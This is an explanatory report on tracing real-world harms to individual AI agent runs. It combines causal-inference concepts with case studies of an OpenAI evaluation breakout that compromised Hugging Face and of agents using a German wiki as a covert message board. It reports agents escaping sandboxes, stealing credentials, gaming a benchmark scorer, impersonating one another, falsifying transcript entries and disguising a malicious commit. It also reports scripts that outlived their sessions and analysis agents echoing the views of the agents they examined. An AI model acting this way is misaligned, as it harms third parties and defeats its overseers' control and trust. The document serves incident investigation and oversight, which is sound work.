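# Tracing real-world effects back to the actions of individual AI agents

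## What has to be shown to trace an effect to an agent's action

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by acting on other systems. Most current agents consist of a large language model and software that lets the model plan a step, carry it out with a tool such as a web browser or a company's ordering system, read the result and plan again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary prompt to a model. An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, and many runs of the same model can be active at once. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and controls it.

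Tracing an effect to an agent means connecting something that happened in the world, such as a crashed server or a late parcel, to a particular action in a particular run. Several parties may want this connection made. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of agents and robots, lists the operator who has to decide what to fix, the insurer who prices the loss, the regulator who demands an account and the vendor whose component is blamed.

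In an everyday example, a café chain has handed its purchasing to an agent. On Monday evening the agent reads that paper cups are running low and orders forty cases through a wholesaler's API, which lets other programs place orders. On Tuesday morning an employee in the wholesaler's warehouse opens the order, decides to ship it that day, and takes a bakery's flour off the van to make room. The flour arrives on Wednesday, a day late. The bakery has never dealt with the café chain and does not know that it uses an agent.

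### Three separate questions

Actor attribution means establishing which agent run, model or operator performed an action. For the cups, the evidence is in the wholesaler's activity log, which records the actions that outsiders take on its system, and the café chain's transcript, which stores the run's inputs, outputs, tool calls and sometimes the model's reasoning. If the same order number appears in both, the chain and the wholesaler can agree on who sent the order, but neither record mentions flour.

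Causal attribution means establishing what difference an action made to an outcome. The warehouse employee could give a good answer on Tuesday afternoon because she took the flour off the van herself and remembers why. She may not know whether an agent, a script or a purchasing manager sent the order, but her answer does not depend on that.

Effect discovery means finding out that a consequence occurred. The bakery knows by Tuesday noon that its flour has not come, but not who sent which order or what happened in the warehouse. The café chain has the transcript but doesn't know about the delay, and it has no reason to look further because its cups came on time. The bakery's lost day is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the task and its measured result. A task score measures whether the agent completed its assigned task, so the agent would get full marks here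 for the right cups at the right price.

The people harmed by an agent's action may not notice the harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that gives an agent the standing goal of hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens applications, holds interviews, makes the final choice and later analyses how the recruits perform. A bias in its choices could be hard to see in any single hire. The worst of it might appear only in a comparison across many companies that hire this way, and nobody has a particular duty to make that comparison.

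Reid and colleagues combine two of the three questions. They define attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents whose actions produced it and to the people or organisations behind those agents, and they call this a straightforward matter of record keeping when there is only one agent. That is mostly right for actor attribution. But the café case has only one agent, and even if both companies had perfect records of what it did, those records would not show whether the flour would have gone out on Tuesday without the order.

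### The effect of an action

The usual definition of an effect is a difference between two outcomes:

effect = Y(a) − Y(a′)

Here *a* is the action the agent took, *a′* is a stated alternative, and Y is the outcome of interest under each. Let Y be the number of days the flour is late, so that Y(a) = 1. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and with agents the choice of alternative matters a good deal. If *a′* is "no order on Monday", the flour travels on Tuesday, Y(a′) = 0 and the effect is one day. If *a′* is "the purchasing manager orders by hand", and the manager would have ordered the same forty cases, the flour still comes off the van, Y(a′) = 1 and the effect is zero.

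Both figures are correct. "The agent caused the delay" is incomplete until someone names *a′*. A café chain considering a return to human purchasing needs the comparison with its manager. The bakery wants to know why it had no flour, so it needs the comparison with no order. An engineer might prefer a comparison with the same order delivered on Thursday, because the engineer could change the delivery day.

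Only one of the two outcomes happens, so no one can observe both. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The agent sent the order, so Tuesday without the order is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the action had been different or absent. Holland describes two ways around the problem, but both rest on assumptions that are usually impossible to test.

One way to estimate what would have happened without the agent's action is to assume that things behave alike on different occasions. Someone who flicks a light switch can reasonably believe they know how the room looks with the light on and off, unless the light has been flickering by itself. Engineers make a similar assumption when they rerun an agent from a saved point with one step changed and treat the result as what would have happened. This can work for the software, but engineers cannot rerun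 the events outside it, such as what happened in a warehouse on a particular day.

The statistical approach estimates an average effect rather than the effect in a single case. The order goes out on some Mondays, preferably chosen at random, and not on others, and the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average of Y(a) − Y(a′). Such a comparison is misleading under interference, where one participant's treatment changes another's outcome. Suppose the café chain gives the agent to half its branches and leaves human buyers in the rest, while one van serves them all. If the agent's orders crowd the van, the branches with human buyers get later deliveries than they would have without the trial, and the agent looks better than it is.

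Even a flawless trial leaves the single case open. Suppose that the wholesaler finds, over a great many mornings, that the flour is late two times in three when there is a large rush order and one time in three when there is none. The average effect is one third. This Tuesday there was a rush order and the flour was late. How likely is it that the order was the reason? Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019), in *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, work through the same figures for a medicine and the health of schoolchildren, and two quite different warehouses would produce them:

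- In one warehouse, a rush order delays the flour on a third of mornings and changes nothing on the others. On another third of mornings the flour would be late anyway. Half of the late deliveries on rush-order mornings are then due to the order.
- In the other warehouse, a rush order delays the flour on two thirds of mornings, and on the remaining third it prevents a delay, perhaps because a big order persuades the dispatcher to hire a second van. Every late delivery on a rush-order morning is then due to the order.

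The trial results are identical, so the probability that the order caused this particular delay is between one half and one. Running the trial on more mornings would not narrow the range. The lower end is the average effect divided by the chance of a late delivery when there is a rush order (1/3 ÷ 2/3), and it is the exact probability if rush orders never make a delivery earlier. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this assumption "monotonicity" and require both it and exogeneity for such a ratio to represent the probability of causation. Exogeneity means roughly that nothing else influences both the order and the delay.

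Even a detailed record of the steps in between may narrow the range only slightly. Dawid and colleagues showed this mathematically under generous conditions, with a long chain of yes-or-no steps in which the investigator knows exactly how likely each step makes the next and observes a positive result at every step. For a chain whose steps are all alike, the range in the medicine example moved only from 0.5–1 to 0.58–1, however many steps the investigator could see. A single well-placed observation can do more. If only the order could have led the employee to clear the van, and clearing the van always delays flour that would otherwise arrive on time, then knowing that she cleared it puts the probability that the order caused the delay at two thirds. The remaining third is the chance that the flour would have been late anyway.

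Evidence of a broken link in the chain is stronger. If the van left before the employee opened the order, the order did not delay the flour, and no further statistics are needed. An investigator can therefore use records of intermediate steps to rule out an agent's action as the cause more easily than to establish that it was the cause. These limits apply when the investigator knows only the probabilities along the chain. Knowing the circumstances, such as how full the van already was, can narrow the range much further.

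### The but-for test and overdetermination

The but-for test treats an action as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury and negligence cases. In the notation above, an action passes if Y(a) differs from Y(a′), where *a′* is the absence of the action. The test counts the agent's order, the employee's decision to clear the van, and the wholesaler's earlier decision to own only one van as causes, and it does not rank them.

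It fails more seriously when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. If a second café chain's purchasing agent also orders forty cases that evening, either order alone is enough to push the flour off the van, and the van can carry both orders once the flour is gone.

| First chain's order | Second chain's order | Bakery's flour |
|---|---|---|
| sent | sent | late |
| sent | not sent | late |
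| not sent | sent | late |
| not sent | not sent | on time |

The top row shows what happened. If either chain's order is removed alone, the flour is still late, so each operator can truthfully claim that its agent made no difference. By the but-for test, neither order caused the delay. This is overdetermination, in which several actions are each enough to produce the outcome, so removing any one changes nothing.

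Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the textbook example of an overdetermined effect, a forest fire that either a dropped match or a lightning strike would have started. Two such causes occurring together in a forest is a coincidence, but there is reason to expect it among agents, because operators can start many instances from a single specification and, as Reid and colleagues point out, any flaw in the specification then appears in all of them. For example, two café chains that bought the same agent product with the same reorder threshold may well send the same order on the same evening. Du and Chen call harmful outcomes in multi-agent systems "routinely overdetermined" and criticize existing methods for naming a single culprit.

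Timing can change the answer. Suppose the employee opens the first chain's order at seven and takes the flour off, then opens the second chain's order at eight, when the flour is already back on the shelf. The first order did the damage, which the second would otherwise have done. Philosophers call this preemption. Under the but-for test, the first order still doesn't count as a cause, because without it the second would have displaced the flour an hour later.

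The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation to deal with such cases, and Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest to apply. The analyst removes the suspected cause and may hold any other facts fixed as they actually were. If the analyst removes the first order and holds fixed the fact that the second order did not displace any flour, the flour travels on Tuesday, so the first order is a cause. The second order is not a cause, because removing it makes no difference whichever facts are held fixed.

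When the two orders work together, as in the table, removing either one alone does not change the outcome, even with other facts held fixed. Only removing both does, so the 2015 definition counts the pair as the cause and each order as part of it. The earlier versions also let the analyst suppose the other order absent, so they count each order as a cause in its own right. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several refinements that researchers have proposed since. Researchers who replay agent runs have taken up the further problem of how to share responsibility among several agents.

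For an investigator, the practical difficulty comes earlier, in choosing a model of the situation. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, stress that every verdict holds only relative to the chosen model, and that two closely related models can give opposite verdicts. A model that records only whether each order was sent and whether the flour was late cannot distinguish two orders acting together from one order taking effect first. The investigator must add an entry for which order emptied the van, and will have to guess it unless the warehouse recorded when the employee opened each order and moved the flour.

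### How the link weakens at each hop

The café chain's agent affected the bakery through an API, an employee and a van. At the API, the common problem is a shared account. If the agent, the purchasing manager and a nightly script all log in with the same credentials, the wholesaler's log shows only that an order came from the café chain, not which of them placed it. According to Chan and colleagues, the company that runs an agent as a service can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store them to protect users' privacy, while the provider of an outside tool sees only the requests that reach its own service. Details that would link an order to a particular run of the agent also tend to be lost as data passes between systems.

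The employee's decision also makes the effect harder to trace. Although she could have sent the cups on Wednesday or called a second van, the order still had an effect, because she moved the flour in response to it and would otherwise have left it alone. But showing this requires evidence of what she would have decided without the order, and the only evidence may be her own recollection.

A human step also reduces the average effect. Dawid and colleagues prove that average effects multiply along a simple chain, in which each step acts only on the next and no outside factor affects two steps. If a large order raises the chance that the employee clears space by 0.5, and clearing space raises the chance of a late delivery by 0.6, the order raises that chance by 0.3. Two more steps at 0.5 each reduce the effect to 0.075. A trial would need a great many orders to detect an effect that small, even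 though in some individual cases the delivery would have been on time without the order.

Lay judgement is also an unreliable guide when people and AI systems share a causal chain. The experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) split an AI system into a language model and an agentic tool, and participants judged the agentic tool more causal. How finely an investigator divides the chain may therefore affect whom a jury blames. Outsiders cannot always see these divisions. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may build a system for human customers and suppliers without realising that some of them have begun to use agents. If the wholesaler gives the employee's job to an agent, a transcript may contain the missing explanation, but the café chain has no right to read it.

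Aggregation can make it impossible to trace a change to any individual order. Suppose the wholesaler adds up the week's orders for cups and gives the flour's shelf space to cups whenever the total passes 1,000 cases. If the total is 1,020, the café chain's forty cases are a but-for cause of the change, since the total would have been 980 without them. If the total is 1,400, neither that order nor any other order of that size is a but-for cause. The agent's action and log entry are the same in both cases. Halpern discusses an election won by 17 votes to 2, in which the older definitions count all 17 voters as causes of the victory. That may be reasonable for elections, but it does not help identify a particular agent.

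Delay adds possible explanations and removes evidence. If the bakery loses a restaurant customer three weeks after the flour arrives late, the cause could be the late flour, a price rise, a poor batch of bread or something else that happened in those weeks. Chan and colleagues note that significant effects may arrive after an agent has stopped running, or after its user has started another one with the same inputs and memory, so logs would have to outlast the agent and investigators might have to combine several of them. In 2024, however, some cloud providers offered certain customers language models without logging. Under Google's version of that arrangement, records lasted 72 hours, so they would have been gone more than two weeks before the bakery lost its customer.

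## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face: matching two companies' records

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems and gained access to some internal data and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent framework that carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know who was operating the agents. It also could not tell whether they ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the intruder only as an "AI agent framework".

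The operator was OpenAI, whose agents had broken out of an internal test. Like the bakery in the café example, Hugging Face soon noticed the harm. Unlike the bakery, it also had plenty of evidence of what the intruder had done, but it lacked actor attribution.

### How the two companies made the connection

OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report how it found out what the agents had done.

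On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They still had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July the responders searched files that the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and found Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the intrusion. Its investigation had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned of its part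 in the attack through this exchange.

OpenAI writes only that the credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The caution makes sense, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials in places open to anyone. The login for the Organization 1 account was also publicly exposed, so an unrelated intruder could have used either. The hostname is stronger evidence because it belonged to a server inside OpenAI, and it is very unlikely that all three matched by coincidence.

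The timing also involved some luck, because the 19 July alert would not have come if the agents had stopped when the compromise of Hugging Face ended on 13 July. The alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI writes that this activity had no part in the compromise.

OpenAI had received earlier signs. An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were leaving messages for one another on an internal server, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the same server offline. After finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, responders took it out of service and blocked the routes the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In June its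 staff traced odd behaviour to the right evaluation without outside help, but they did not yet know that agents from such evaluations could do serious damage to another company.

### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July, and six days later Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its main numbers in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

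Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face. The agents had taken over someone else's code sandbox to use as a base, and they left logs there. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face combined those logs with its own. Without the sandbox logs, it would have seen the agents' requests arrive but much less of what they did between requests.

The total of 17,600 actions includes more than what the agents did to Hugging Face. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 3,779 actions on 9 July and 1,135 on 10 July. Those actions, more than a quarter of the total, came before the agents had breached any of Hugging Face's production systems. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and led to nothing. An investigator still has to read the failures to find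 the few actions that worked.

Hugging Face used a language model for most of that reading. The company first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It estimates that using the model cut days of work to hours.

Investigators also had to distinguish the parties named in the evidence from the party responsible. The code sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing provider, so its traffic could easily have led them to suspect Modal or the customer. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents never compromised Modal's own infrastructure. Hugging Face also said that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running the evaluation, which OpenAI had set up on its own machines. The stolen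 credentials belonged to people who were not involved in the attack. A log entry normally shows whose account or machine an action came from, but during an intrusion that owner is often not the person or agent who performed the action.

Hugging Face had less evidence about how many agents were involved and what they were trying to do. Its timeline refers to "the agent" and presents the intrusion as an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Outside investigators who later read the agents' transcripts at OpenAI counted about 700 runs in the attack and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's own report still describes the aim as finding or stealing solutions, which does not fully agree with the investigators' conclusion. The evidence for either reading is in the agents' recorded reasoning, which Hugging Face did not have.

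Hugging Face is similarly limited in what it can establish about the damage. It found that the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if the logs investigators reviewed show no bulk extraction, data may still have left by a route those logs did not cover.

### Tracing messages to runs inside OpenAI

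OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the operator within about a day of the alert, but working out which runs had done what took far longer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attempt. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

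Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym runs in parallel. Some tasks were impossible because the vulnerability the agent had to use could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on the internal server from which they installed software packages. METR calls this the message board. Agents in about 1,200 runs used it between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

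Shared credentials made it harder to tell these runs apart. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research runs logged in to the package server with the same credential. OpenAI removed that credential from new runs after the outage of 4 July. But on 10 July one run found credentials belonging to Hugging Face users (OpenAI counts 14) and posted them on the message board for everyone. From then on, an entry in Hugging Face's logs under one of those users' names could have come from any of hundreds of runs, on either of two models. OpenAI describes one run that read protected data with a credential it had taken from the board.

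#### Putting the actions in order

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when it took each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct those times within the time and computing power available. METR therefore estimated them. Agents sometimes learn the real time in the course of their work, for instance by asking the computer for the date, and each such moment fixes one point in the transcript. For an action between two fixed points, METR assumed that every step took equally long:

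t = t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two known times, n is the number of steps between them and k is the position of the action. If an agent read the clock at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with 40 steps in between, the tenth step gets the time 10:05.

To test the method, METR hid known times and estimated them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the method works best where they are dense. OpenAI also looked up exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates for these were all within a few minutes.

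SC Media reports that a threat-intelligence team found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had been storing files. The team catalogued 544 objects there, the last uploaded at 01:38 UTC on 12 July. METR, working from OpenAI's transcripts, found that a large share of the runs on the message board had stopped all at once at around 01:30 that night, for reasons it could not determine. The Hugging Face record provides a check from outside OpenAI, and the two companies' times agree to within minutes.

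A timestamp error of a few minutes doesn't change the overall account of the attack, but it can matter a great deal in working out which of several runs was first to do something they all did in quick succession. METR found at least three runs that seem to have worked out a widely copied technique before the run that publicised it, and lists inaccurate timestamps as one possible explanation.

#### How much of the activity the transcripts covered

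METR's main method was message tracing. The investigators took a message from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written it and for the runs that had later read it. This showed them what a run had been doing when it posted the message and what other runs did in response. It also let them measure how many transcripts they were missing.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. METR drew 100 random messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of them to a run in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity, so the search for suspicious content had missed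 most of the participants.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and pulled every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. This brought the collection to about 1,300 transcripts. METR drew another 100 messages, and this time an analysis agent located the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, it identified the run but not the action, mostly because the transcript broke off too early or had lost a section when the agent's computing environment was reset. It found no source for the last one.

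METR concludes that the runs in its collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. The sample supports the first figure fairly well. If 5% of messages had come from runs outside the collection, a random sample of 100 would include at most one of them less than 4% of the time. The second figure is less certain, since 93 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 86% to 97%. But METR also estimated the losses from resets by a different method and got 3–4%, which is consistent with this figure.

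Both percentages apply to the message board. A run that attacked Hugging Face without ever posting there would leave no message for METR to sample, and the search for the board's address could miss it too. Agents also passed some files to each other through outside services, though METR's scans of the transcripts suggest that this made up only a small minority of the communication.

#### Names and models

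The agents signed their messages with names they had made up, such as JAN183411. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to one run, because anybody could post under any name. Message tracing showed that most names consistently referred to a single run, but there were exceptions. On 13 July, one agent posted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not who that was. Signed messages made up well under 1% of the total.

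The models involved were much easier to identify. METR estimates that about 95% of the runs in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that OpenAI was testing with its safeguards reduced. METR could not exclude a small contribution from other models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was larger on the board, at about a tenth (122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI's search found). These figures count runs and do not measure how much of the damage each model caused. OpenAI also considers the research model the main driver, but its report lists several things that GPT-5.6 runs did themselves, including running code on a Hugging Face server and copying rows from a private dataset into a public one.

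### From the operator to a single run

In METR's chronology, several runs could count as the one that broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 9 July the run that had founded the message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked the others for credentials. A run called 38148c found credentials the next day, and early on 11 July it was the first to extract data from a Hugging Face server. Another run reproduced the result and posted instructions, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon JAN183411 gained much deeper access and began to coordinate the rest.

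According to OpenAI's account, one run worked out how to execute its own commands on Hugging Face's servers before any agent had done so. It confirmed that the method was sound but went no further. Soon afterwards another run used the same method, and it may have added little beyond going ahead. The first run belongs in the explanation alongside the second only if the second got the idea from it.

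In its summary, OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to "an instance" of the research model, which suggests that a single run carried it out. METR traced the two decisive steps, the first extraction of data and the deeper access that followed, to two different runs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it, so nobody has publicly reconciled the two accounts. OpenAI's wording may just be loose, but an investigator who relied on it would look for one run that carried out both steps, and the transcripts do not seem to contain one.

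Assignments complicate attribution in another way. About ten hours after the message board began, a second run joined with the same task as the founder and a larger budget. It took over the founder's notes and began handing out work, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Out of 30 randomly chosen runs, nine had received an assignment from it, directly or through another run, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. That much influence doesn't establish responsibility for the attack. METR found that this run was not among the attack's main coordinators, and most of its assignments concerned other ways of fooling the scorer.

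The runs also exchanged around 6,000 files on the board, many of them compressed bundles, and agents ran scripts that others had written. In such cases, the harmful command is in the transcript of the run that executed the script, but the reasoning behind it is in another transcript, perhaps from the day before. Some scripts kept running unattended. One of the 100 messages METR sampled came from a background script about three and a half hours after the last entry in the transcript of the run that had started the script.

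The difference each run made is even harder to establish, and there is some evidence of overdetermination. Of 533 runs that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, so removing any one of them would probably have changed little. The founder may not have been a but-for cause, because other agents had set up a different message board five hours earlier without the founder's knowledge. The case for 38148c is stronger, because it found both the credentials and the first way in. But hundreds of other runs were working on similar problems, and nobody has shown that they would have failed without it.

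The natural way to find out would be to run the agents again without 38148c, which would give the best counterfactual evidence. METR could not have done this even on a small scale, because OpenAI had taken the reasonable safety measure of deactivating and encrypting the research model after the incident and no longer allowed its own researchers to use it.

There is better evidence about the conditions that the runs shared. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks may not be the whole explanation, since a run that cannot solve its task also tends to keep going for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board. After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises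 systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model worked with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This test compares two stated alternatives over many runs, and it gives OpenAI something it can change. Knowing that 38148c found the credentials would not help much in preventing the next incident, because a different run might find them.

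### Gaps in the evidence

OpenAI limited METR's examination to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed anything, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. The scope excluded the extent of the damage, attacks on other targets, the quality of OpenAI's response, and the agents' activity inside OpenAI after 13 July, including the events that triggered the alert on 19 July.

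OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says so. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their claims.

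The records are incomplete and in places unreliable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control of the server to delete or edit messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did so extensively but cannot rule it out. Agents had also falsified some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

A more serious weakness is that the investigators could read only a tiny part of the material. There were well over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of their own. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR writes that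 a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that no human team could have analyzed as much material in six days.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, so METR was asking a model to report on its own runs and those of a close relative. Hugging Face had analysed its logs with a model from another developer. METR noticed no lies, but it is not confident that it would have caught them. METR did notice that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, and that agent suggested that the first might have made the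 behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved it.

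## The German wiki: identifying agents from what they left behind

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before May 2026, when AI agents began using it as a message board. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, independent researchers who publish as the Nightingale Collective, described the episode in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* and named OpenAI as the agents' operator. The researchers had only the traces that the agents had left in public, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion could read internal records.

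Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts that the researchers found the wiki after the Hugging Face attack, while looking for traces that other agents had left on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from another developer, to list kinds of website where agents might be able to post, and its answers included early wikis. A moderator had deleted the agents' pages from DseWiki, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history and published the data.

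The researchers counted about 18,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) places roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki and the rest on other sites, though some press accounts place them all on DseWiki. The wiki had been getting only two edits a year, so almost everything new in June came from the agents or from the moderator cleaning up after them, which made the agents' edits easier to identify. On a busy site, the researchers would first have had to separate the agents' edits from those of thousands of people.

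The agents first posted on 24 May, and the moderator started removing their pages on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week starting 16 June. The editing stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

### Five clues and their other explanations

The agents used more than 3,700 names. Roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). These names are the most direct clue but also the easiest to fake, since anyone could post under any name. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that some of the posts discussed impersonating the wiki's moderators.

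A name can also mislead without anyone intending to deceive. Language models sometimes claim to come from a company that did not make them, because their training data include text from other companies' models. If a business builds an agent on one of OpenAI's models, the agent may call itself an OpenAI researcher even though the business operates it. The large number of names is also weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that read one another's posts may have copied one another's style.

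About 98.5% of the edits in one large subset came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that rents out computers. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies, some of them to run OpenAI's models, so the addresses don't single out OpenAI. They are evidence against a prankster working from home or a loose group of people running agents on their own machines.

A more specific address would have helped, though perhaps only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* lists the addresses that certain products use to connect to other services, so a website owner can sometimes tell that a visitor is using, for example, OpenAI's cloud coding tool. But Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes that agent's access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control it. A matching address would therefore identify OpenAI's product but not the person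 who gave it instructions.

The posts were mostly answers and source links for timed tasks that required looking up facts on the web over several rounds. Some agents tried to predict the next questions. Others kept "heartbeat" pages, which helped them work out when their sessions were about to end. This looks like a developer training or testing a model, since an ordinary customer has little reason to give thousands of agents such tasks. However, universities, rival AI companies and independent evaluators also run such tests, sometimes on OpenAI's models.

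On 21 June someone visited the wiki from an address on OpenAI's network in San Francisco and browsed it as a person would. An address registered to a company is much better evidence of who is visiting than one rented from a cloud provider, because few outsiders can use it. The visit shows that somebody at OpenAI was interested in the wiki, but that person could have been following up a complaint or investigating what a customer was doing with OpenAI's models.

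The editing stopped the next day. Von Arx and her colleagues concluded that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. But the test could also have reached its scheduled end, or they could have stopped for no visible reason, as many of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack once did. If OpenAI did shut the agents down in June, the burst of edits in July came from either agents it missed or another group that started later.

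### Combining the clues

None of these clues is conclusive alone. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue favours one explanation over another: it is the probability of seeing the clue if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Clues are independent if, under either explanation, seeing one does not change the probability of seeing another. The ratios for independent clues can simply be multiplied:

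final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before looking at the clues, an investigator puts the odds that OpenAI operated the agents at 1 to 9 (a 10% probability).

| Clue | Probability if OpenAI ran the agents | Probability if someone else did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names referring to OpenAI | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Azure addresses | 80% | 20% | 4 |
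| Posts about timed tests | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Visit from OpenAI's network | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| Halt the next day | 50% | 5% | 10 |

The product of the ratios is 24,000, so the final odds are about 2,700 to 1 that OpenAI was the operator.

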